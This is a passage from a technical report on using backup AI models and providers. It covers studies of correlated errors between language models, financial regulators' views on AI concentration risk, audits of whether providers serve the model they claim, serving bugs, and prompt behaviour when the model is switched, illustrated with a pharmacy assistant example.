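The idle backup is useful once someone discovers the fault, because the operator can move everyone to B by hand. This shortens the exposure but doesn't limit how many customers the fault reaches before then. The backup may also have an unnoticed fault of its own, since it normally answers so few questions. In a standing split, B's model answers questions every day, so people are more likely to notice its faults before an outage at A sends everyone to it.

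### How financial supervisors separate the two risks

A whole industry can resemble this kind of split. If every bank uses a different model, a fault in one model affects only one bank's customers, but banks that all use the same model share its faults, even if each has an excellent plan for outages. Financial supervisors have to consider both shared faults and outages, which they treat as separate risks.

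The Financial Stability Board (2024), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists "third-party dependencies" and "market correlations" among the vulnerabilities that AI could make worse. These terms refer to firms relying on a few outside suppliers and to firms acting alike because their models or data are alike. The board called on authorities to monitor AI more closely, assess whether their existing rules were adequate, and improve their supervisory capabilities, including with AI tools.

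The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey with 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Many authorities asked firms about their use of AI from outside suppliers, but only a few collected data on correlations, for instance by looking for patterns in AI-driven decisions or asking firms to rank the risk of herding. Some assessed correlations together with supplier concentration. That is a reasonable place to start, since firms that share a supplier may share a model, though firms with different suppliers may also do so.

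The board recommended that national authorities use indicators it had compiled, work more closely with the firms they supervise and share more data with each other. It also encouraged international bodies to align their definitions and fill gaps in the data. Its one detailed case study covers suppliers and includes possible indicators of how critical a service is and how easily a firm could replace it. Finding out whether two banks' models would make the same mistake is much harder than asking a bank who its supplier is.

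The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) makes a similar distinction. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It also warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and react alike under stress. It listed disruption at AI suppliers separately, as a particular concern if firms can't move quickly to another supplier. A gateway helps with supplier disruption but does nothing about the first two problems if a firm's usual model has the common weakness.

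The committee did not propose new rules for AI at that point. It planned to monitor the risks through regular surveys of firms, a consortium on AI, and information from markets and supervisors, and then decide whether further measures were needed.

In correlated trading, selling a falling share may be sensible for one fund but dangerous when every fund does it at once. The pharmacy's problem is different because a wrong dose is wrong no matter what other pharmacies' assistants recommend. Better models wouldn't necessarily solve the trading problem. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee recognized in its November 2026 assessment that AI agents could put pressure on markets even when each one works as intended.

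Both bodies continued this work in 2026. In June, the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms, including board oversight, model selection, performance management and human oversight. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) summarizes them. The Financial Stability Board (2026) took comments until 22 July and planned a final version for later in the year. Practices like these can improve each firm's choice of model, but firms that follow the same advice could still all choose the same one.

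The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) kept the Bank's separate categories. The letter was addressed to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank rejected the criticism and said it was running simulations and scenario analyses, including tests for herding. In the Bank's Project Logos, AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. The Bank runs the project with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

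The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that AI is deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited for now, but wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter.

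## Why different models make the same mistakes

If two banks choose different models, or a pharmacy splits its customers between two, this limits the effect of a fault in one model only if the other doesn't share it. Similarly, using one model to check another's answers helps only with errors the two don't share. When a gateway just passes on one model's answer, overlap between models' errors doesn't affect the error rate. Researchers have compared models' errors in several ways since 2024, and almost every comparison found more overlap than independent errors would produce. They disagree about how much more and why.

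Two models can get the same question wrong by giving different answers or the same one. Suppose provider A's model approves a single 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol and provider B's approves 1,500 mg. Both are wrong, but comparing them would reveal a problem. If both approve 2,000 mg, the comparison would seem to confirm the dose.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, ran the largest comparison. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

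$$P(\text{A and B choose the same option} \mid \text{both are wrong})$$

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so leaving out the questions that either model got right keeps accuracy from distorting the result.

Two of the three datasets come from public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement measured |
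|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (open models) | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

The chance rate on HELM is one in three because each question has three wrong options. On Hugging Face the number of options varies from 3 to 10, so the chance rate is an average,

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10} p_k\,\frac{1}{k-1} = 0.127$$

where $p_k$ is the share of questions with *k* options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, and so did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

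For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs by hand and measured how much each model's ratings differed from their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Résumé ratings are subjective, though, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable opinion that the researchers didn't hold.

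In a regression, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed, a shared developer mattered less than one might expect. It added 2.2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face, but its effect on the résumés was too small to distinguish from zero. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face.

On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect. By the regression's estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both miss, compared with 60% for two average models. Kim and colleagues conclude that models are converging in their errors as they improve. But better models may also be better at ruling out implausible options, leaving only the most tempting wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike,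 although some are closer to correct.

The most striking pair on HELM was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those, differing on only about four. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A customer who used one as a backup for the other would have had models from two companies but almost no behavioral diversity on these questions.

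Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used one of the 20 language models, picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared error explains only part of the gap.

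### Hard questions and faulty ones

An earlier study showed that faulty test questions can make such measurements misleading. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, and found that every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. But on six of the seven questions where at least 36 models agreed on the same "wrong" answer, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so the answer they shared was right, or at least not clearly wrong.

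In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three newer Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Models tend to favor certain option letters, so Ding calculated the rate of chance agreement from how often each model picked each letter when it was wrong.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Rate expected by chance |
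|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The models tended to repeat these shared wrong answers when Ding asked the questions again, so repetition would not have exposed them. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, and the sample is tiny. Some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, and all four models missed six of them.

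Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain option letters. This pattern depended mostly on one very small model. Overlap of this kind would disappear when a pharmacy customer types a question in plain words, because the model has no letters to choose from.

The most serious challenge to Kim and colleagues' interpretation comes from Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They reanalyzed the same two leaderboards but allowed some questions to be harder than others. If two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, their errors will overlap even if the models have nothing else in common. In their statistical model, the probability that model *j* is right on item *i* is

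$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a function that converts the total into a probability. They then looked for correlation that this formula did not explain. Much of the apparent excess disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

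This doesn't prove that the models are independent. Each "item" was a question combined with one of its options, so if every model tends to pick the same wrong option, the formula treats that as a property of the question. The result also depended on which models were analyzed. OpenAI's models looked independent of each other when Jo and colleagues analyzed them alone, but correlated once other companies' models were added, because the formula then measured difficulty across a broader set of models. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible formula can make any pattern of errors look independent. They could not tell whether HELM's models are independent or so alike that the data can't reveal it.

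The raw overlap is the more useful number for the pharmacy. When both models get a dosing question wrong, B's model can't correct A's, even if they failed only because the question is hard. The adjusted number helps in judging whether replacing B's model with a less similar one would do any good.

### How much a second model adds

Kim and colleagues' models are all at least a year and a half old. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested two newer ones, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4. They asked both to judge true and false statements about the closing values of a stock index, the scores of basketball games and winning lottery numbers, from 2002 to 2024. Each judgment was a yes or a no, so whenever both models were wrong they also agreed. The ratio in the table is

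$$\frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(\text{A wrong}) \times P(\text{B wrong})}$$

which equals 1 if the errors are independent.

| | Stock index | Basketball | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted a false statement | 3.0% (ratio 3.32) | 17.2% (2.28) | 40.2% (1.38) |
| Both rejected a true statement | 0.4% (2.26) | 2.4% (1.42) | 8.2% (1.28) |

The ratios can't be compared directly across topics. The models accepted false lottery numbers about half the time, so the lottery ratio could not have gone above about 1.9. For stocks, if the two models accepted false statements about equally often, each did so about 9.5% of the time, and about a third of each model's errors were on statements the other also got wrong. That is more than three times the share independence predicts, but each model still rejected about two thirds of the false statements the other accepted.

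Other studies convert the average correlation ρ between *n* models' errors into an *effective number* of independent opinions:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The same arithmetic limits the benefit of splitting customers among several models. As *n* grows, the effective number levels off at 1/ρ.

| Task | Answers combined | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit with unlimited models |
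|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough numerical estimates by small models | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| Judging how two sentences relate | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Deciding whether software packages involve cryptography | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The first row comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the second from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and the third from *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026). In the first study, repeated answers from a single model correlated at 0.91, so 30 of them were equivalent to only 1.1 independent answers. Switching to a different model therefore helped more than asking the same one again, but less than the number of models would suggest.

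Correlated forecasting errors can also overstate how much models share a bias. Each error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro describes the three as "a single oracle with noise", but the shared outcomes inflate those correlations. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, which is better evidence of a common bias.

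### Open-ended answers

Many requests have no single correct answer, so researchers measure how similar the responses are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They compared the responses' *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

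Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that those percentages exaggerate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and these typically scored 70% to 72%. This higher baseline did not explain all of the similarity, since pairs in the original study exceeded 80% two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

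The re-examination doesn't show that models are varied. Among 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people today would do so. Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out the hivemind, but they conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish it.

Similar wording is also weak evidence that models make the same mistakes. Models can choose similar metaphors for time without any of them being wrong, and two answers about paracetamol could score as nearly identical in wording while recommending different doses.

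### Invented software packages and unsafe answers

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and this mistake is easier to count. Programmers often build software from ready-made packages that they download from public registries. If someone later publishes harmful code under a name that a model invented, a programmer who follows the model's advice could install it.

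Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. Together the models invented 2,282 different names, and all five invented 104 of them. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but account for 42% of the times a model recommended a nonexistent package. The models therefore repeat the shared names more often than the others, and a programmer who ran into one could easily get it again from another company's model.

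Most invented names were invented by only some of the models. To compare two models, Churilov divided the number of names both had invented by the number at least one had invented. The average was 22%. The highest figure, 34%, was for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. One of the lowest, 18%, was for two models from the same company, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models suggested at least 23 package names that had once belonged to malicious software, since removed from the registries. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov published the names by accident but found no sign that this led to more registrations, though the study could have detected only a large increase.

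There is much less evidence on whether models share other unsafe responses. The studies of test questions count wrong answers without separating harmless ones from dangerous ones. Safety tests that report only each model's rate of harmful answers don't show whether the same requests caused different models to fail. Barbonus and colleagues found shared errors in kidney dosing, but these involved so few patients that they are only a hint. Factual errors and invented packages are not independent across models, so it would be unwise to assume that unsafe responses are, but the size of the overlap is unknown.

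### Where the similarity comes from

The simplest cause is that two products can run the same model, or models built from the same weights. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Llama model that can process images agreed with the text-only model it was based on for 97% of their shared errors. Microsoft builds Copilot on OpenAI's GPT models, so Copilot and ChatGPT can run the same model. These connections are known, while the one between the Google and Writer models is an inference. But shared weights would explain their 99.87% agreement far more easily than two companies making the same 3,100 mistakes by coincidence.

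Misleading or ambiguous inputs can cause shared errors in otherwise unrelated models. Bradley's faulty test questions, for example, produced near-unanimous "errors". The pharmacy could have a similar problem if a customer asks whether it is safe to take two more tablets but doesn't mention their strength or the time of the last dose. Every model that answers without asking for these details is guessing, and they may all make the same guess. A better form, or an instruction to ask a follow-up question, would probably help more here than adding another model.

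Researchers most often suggest overlapping training data as the explanation. Developers collect much of the same public text, so they also collect the same misconceptions. Churilov suggests that tutorials that use a package's informal name could teach every model the same wrong name. In the pharmacy's case, web pages might mention paracetamol's daily maximum more often than its single-dose limit, which could lead both models to miss the limit. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

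An experiment by Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, supports part of this explanation. They took a version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained it on about 1,000 examples, including 30 that showed it what a metaphor looks like, none of them about time. When they asked it for metaphors about time, it already favored a river. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich didn't change this, though five to seven copies eventually did. The preference for rivers must therefore have come mostly from *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. But the experiment traced a habit in only one model, so it doesn't show that two companies' models share habits because their data overlap. In a preliminary analysis, how often an idea appeared in the training text also did not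 by itself predict the model's favorites.

Models may also learn from each other, either because a developer trains one on another's answers or because those answers have spread across the web. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which training on synthetic text reduced the variety of a model's output. This may explain why rival companies' models resemble each other, but that is unproven. Jiang and colleagues mention it as one possibility, and Churilov could not tell whether the large overlap between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's invented names came from shared data or from similar naming habits.

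Companies commonly train a smaller model to learn from their own larger one, which is called *distillation*. Davidson and colleagues found that only 6% to 7% of the correct answers from mid-sized Gemini and GPT models were to questions that the largest model in the family failed to answer correctly. For the smallest models, the figure was below 1%. Smaller models answer fewer factual questions correctly even without distillation, so these figures don't isolate its effect, but they do suggest that a cheaper model from the same provider is a poor choice for catching the larger one's factual errors.

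Similar feedback methods are the most disputed cause. After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and to give the kinds of answers people prefer. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites studies that identify these later stages as the main reason models' output becomes less varied. Fortier and colleagues found that responses were already very similar after the first of these stages, instruction training, and that the later feedback stages added little. They conclude that instruction training reveals and strengthens habits from pretraining. Both accounts concern how varied a model's responses are, so it is an inference that similar feedback makes models from different companies share factual errors. The inference is reasonable for habits such as sounding confident or agreeing with the user.

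### Differences an operator can use

The same studies also contain evidence that models complement each other. On Hugging Face, when two models were both wrong, they chose different wrong options 58% of the time. When only one of Davidson and colleagues' two models was right, it was usually Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT 5.4, the weaker model, was right in 7% to 37% of those cases, depending on the topic and task.

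Some models' results differ more from the rest. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's results correlated at only about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most of the others. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one group of models made much the same errors across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90. But on the five questions that separated the models most, that group's deviation scores were above 80%, while a better group's were below 30%. If a model from the first group had failed on those questions, a backup from the better group could have helped, but another model from its own group probably could not.

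*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that developers combining models should consider how well the models complement each other as well as how accurate they are. It proves that if all the models are equally correlated, adding more of them does not necessarily reduce the error rate to zero. A slightly weaker model that fails on different questions can then help more than another strong one.

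An operator can't find such a model by looking at company names. Models from the same developer agreed more in Kim and colleagues' data, but models from the same family were not noticeably more alike in the study of numerical estimates, and Anthropic's two models invented mostly different package names. Correlations also vary between tasks, and developers replace models every few months, so the pharmacy would have to test its two models on its own customers' questions.

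Suppose it collects 1,000 real questions, has both models answer them, and asks pharmacists to mark every answer. The results might look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 910 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 10 |

As in the earlier examples, A's error rate is 4% and B's is 6%. If the errors were independent, B would be wrong on two or three of the 40 questions that A got wrong. It is wrong on 10, or 25%. The pharmacists should recheck those 10, since they may have misread or wrongly marked a question that both models appear to fail. They should also count how often the two models gave the same bad advice. If that happened on eight of the 10 questions, comparing the answers would miss those eight errors but could expose A's other 32.

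Even 1,000 questions give only a rough estimate. With 10 shared errors out of 40, the true share could plausibly be between 14% and 40%. Adding questions of the kind A tends to get wrong would narrow this range faster than adding ordinary ones. The pharmacy would also need to repeat the test when either provider changes its model, because the new version may make different mistakes even if its error rate stays the same.

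## What changes when another model or provider answers

The pharmacists' test of 1,000 questions would measure two models as their providers served them that week. If the gateway later sends a question to a different provider of the same model, the answer can change even though the model's name stays the same. If it sends the question to a different model, that model has to work with the developer's prompt, the conversation so far and the code that reads the answer, and the developer may never have tested it with any of them.

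### One model name, several services

Companies that serve an open-weight model start from the same published weights, but each makes its own choices about how to run them.

One choice is the precision of the model's weights, which developers often publish as 16-bit numbers. A provider can *quantize*, or round, them to 8 or 4 bits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the rounding slightly changes the probabilities of the words the model might write next. Usually nobody would notice, but if "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely as the first word of an answer about a double dose, a small change can reverse their order, and the model will write the rest of the answer to match that word.

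A provider also needs a *chat template*, which turns a list of messages into the single string of text that the model receives. The template adds markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. The developer trains the model with one template, so a provider with an outdated or faulty one gives the model unfamiliar input and may get worse answers. Some providers also add their own instructions, which the customer never sees.

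When a model calls a tool, it writes the call as text, and the provider's *parser* has to recognize the call and convert it to the common format. If the parser misses it, the pharmacy's application receives the call as ordinary text and never searches the customer's prescriptions. A provider with a low limit on answer length could also cut off a warning in the last sentence and still return a status code of 200.

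In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared providers of open-weight models in late 2025. Prices were mostly close to the developer's own, but speed, input limits and error messages varied widely. Some providers reported failures with status 200 and an empty reply, or put the error message inside an apparently successful reply. A gateway that reads only the status code would treat these failures as successes and pass them on. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Several of them work for AI Ping, which routes requests between providers, so they benefit if customers believe that providers differ.

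Quality also varies. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 *endpoints* for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, where an endpoint is one provider's service for one model. The best and worst were 4.8 points apart on a combined quality score and 9.5 points apart on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam. The exam has only 30 questions, so the 9.5-point gap is about three questions and could be partly due to chance.

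### Testing what a provider serves

A customer can't inspect the weights behind an API but can compare the text that comes out. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the API and to a reference copy of the published model. For any two replies to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which both have the same character. The test then computes

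$$D = \bar{s}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \bar{s}_{\text{API,API}} - 2\,\bar{s}_{\text{ref,API}}$$

where each $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between two replies from the sources in the subscript. If the API serves the reference model, its replies resemble the reference's replies as much as they resemble each other, and *D* is close to zero. To find out how large *D* could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the labels "reference" and "API" many times and recompute it. If the real *D* exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the API is serving something different.

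In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, deviated from the weights that Meta had published. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as different from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a separate model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the team did not share its results with the company before publication.

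A deviation doesn't prove that a provider has cheated or that its answers are worse. The size of the deviation was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a coding test. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Gao and colleagues' test rejected genuine models 67% of the time when the provider had only added a system prompt. The paper's own test, based on which of several equivalent tools a model picks, did so only 7% of the time. Serving software can also cause false alarms, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). *DiFR* (2025) found large differences among five public deployments of Llama 3.1 8B, but could not tell heavy quantization from a harmless choice of template.

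These are false alarms for someone trying to catch a provider substituting a cheaper model. The pharmacy has less reason to care about the cause, because an added instruction can change a dosing answer just as rounding can.

Providers seem rarely to substitute an entirely different model for the one they claim to serve. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird", since each model has its own habitual answers. In October 2026, 92 of the 96 endpoints that Parikh could score on OpenRouter matched the model they claimed to serve. One endpoint that claimed to serve Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost certainly running Google's Gemma 4. It identified itself as Gemma, and OpenRouter billed exactly the number of tokens Gemma would have used. The provider maintained that it was serving Maverick, but within a week of Parikh's complaint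 OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

The bad endpoint was one of 96, but on the day of the audit it received four of ten calls to Maverick for which Parikh had not specified a provider. A customer's risk depends on how much traffic the gateway sends to bad endpoints, not on how many there are.

Smaller differences were more common. Answers from 22 of the 96 endpoints differed measurably from other providers' answers for the same model. One reason was the reasoning setting, which determines whether the model works through a problem before it answers. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 used reasoning on at least 99% of calls, three never did, and one did on 38%. A gateway that moves a dosing question from one of the 11 endpoints to one of the three that never reason removes the reasoning step without changing the model's name.

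#### How Moonshot checks providers of Kimi

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tests how well other companies serve them. Its verifier for Kimi K2 replays a fixed set of conversations and compares each provider's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API, as described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's API made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks, an independent provider, made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Every call from both was correctly formed, so a format check would have missed the difference. Moonshot's own faster service made 1,984 calls, which suggests that a difference of one or two percent is normal. In the pharmacy, the missing calls could be prescription searches that the model should have made or searches it didn't need. The verifier can't distinguish between them because it treats Moonshot's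 own behavior as correct.

Some of these problems come from software that many providers share, such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The vLLM post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's near-perfect tool calls with vLLM, and recommends copies of Kimi K2 with a newer chat template. Two providers running vLLM with the old template would have the same fault, even if they shared no hardware.

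Moonshot has since added longer tests. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the long answers in AIME 2025 expose damage from quantization and memory bugs that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and it plans to maintain a public leaderboard. Moonshot competes with the providers it grades, but it knows best how the model should behave.

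### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

Answers can also get worse on a developer's own service. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 without causing an outage.

| Bug | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The load balancer sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. | From 5 August; Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
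| Misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to words that should be rare. | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. | From 25 August; Anthropic reversed the change between 4 and 12 September | Worse answers from Claude Haiku 3.5, and probably from some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

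The third bug could cause a wrong answer even when the model was correct. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find them. This method should have made mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but under some conditions it dropped the most likely one. If "1,000" had been the most likely number after "no more than" and the method had dropped it, the server would have had to pick a different number.

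An earlier workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024. Engineers removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reported. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a customer who asked again could easily get another bad answer.

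OpenAI's customers noticed its December 2024 outage almost at once. Anthropic's misrouting began on 5 August, but the company did not open an incident about answer quality until early September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

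Another host of the same model would have been a good backup. On Amazon Bedrock, the misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service, and on Google's cloud it affected less than 0.0004%. The other two bugs affected neither platform. Running the same model on a second company's infrastructure can therefore provide some behavioral diversity, because the two services share the model's mistakes but not necessarily each other's bugs. However, a gateway would not have switched hosts in response to the bad answers in August 2025, because they came with normal status codes.

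### The same prompt on a different model

Developers usually write a prompt by trying it on one model and changing whatever doesn't work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes the problem this causes when a provider retires a model, which happens roughly every 12 months according to the paper. A new model may do badly in a test only because the prompt suits the old one, so the team has to adapt the prompt before it can judge the new model fairly. A planned migration leaves time to do this, but in a failover the backup model gets the old prompt within seconds.

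The average damage is small in the available studies. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested system prompts optimized for one model on other models, which had to judge whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, but almost 10% of individual answers changed, so most of the changes canceled out in the average. A pharmacy customer who now gets a wrong answer about paracetamol isn't helped by an improvement in another customer's answer.

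A prompt optimized for one model can help or hurt another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 transfers of optimized prompts between models on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually also helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, though by less, and in a few cases performed worse than the original prompt.

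A prompt can also fail completely when it is moved to another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in prompts until they contained only what was necessary for one model, and then ran each shortened prompt on six models. Most of the prompts transferred, but one that worked on Qwen-2.5-32B failed on the other five. Shortening a prompt to save money may therefore make it less suitable for a backup model.

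Switching models sometimes changes behavior very little. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models followed their instructions between 93.8% and 97.1% of the time, and switching between them changed that rate by only 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. These results suggest that a prompt written for one provider's model will probably work on another's, but that a developer can't know without testing it.

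Even a small instruction can have an unexpected effect. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt limiting final answers to under 100 words unless a task required more. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A pharmacy can easily misjudge how a whole prompt will work on a model it rarely uses, given that Anthropic misjudged one line for its own models.

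#### Code written around one model's habits

The code that handles a model's answers can also depend on how that model formats them. Suppose the pharmacy's rule against large single doses looks for numbers followed by "mg", because A's model always writes doses that way. If B's model writes "2 g" or "four 500 mg tablets", the rule finds nothing to block. The rule would then fail during an outage, when a less familiar model is answering.

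Models also differ in which tools they choose. Wang and colleagues offered 36 open-weight models sets of tools that did the same job, and a test of the models' preferences told apart all 630 pairs of them, as well as every pair among nine OpenAI models. If the pharmacy's assistant can look up a drug in either the customer's prescriptions or a general reference, the backup model may favor the general reference and miss a warning specific to that customer.

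Fixed thresholds can also fail when another model answers. Suppose A's model rates the urgency of each question from 0 to 10, and the pharmacy sends everything rated 7 or higher to a pharmacist. B's model ranks the questions in the same order, so it is just as good at recognizing urgent ones, but it rates each question two points lower. The pharmacist now sees only the questions that A would have rated 9 or 10. Lowering the threshold to 5 for B would fix this, but only if someone has compared the two models' ratings beforehand.

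### Conversation history after a switch

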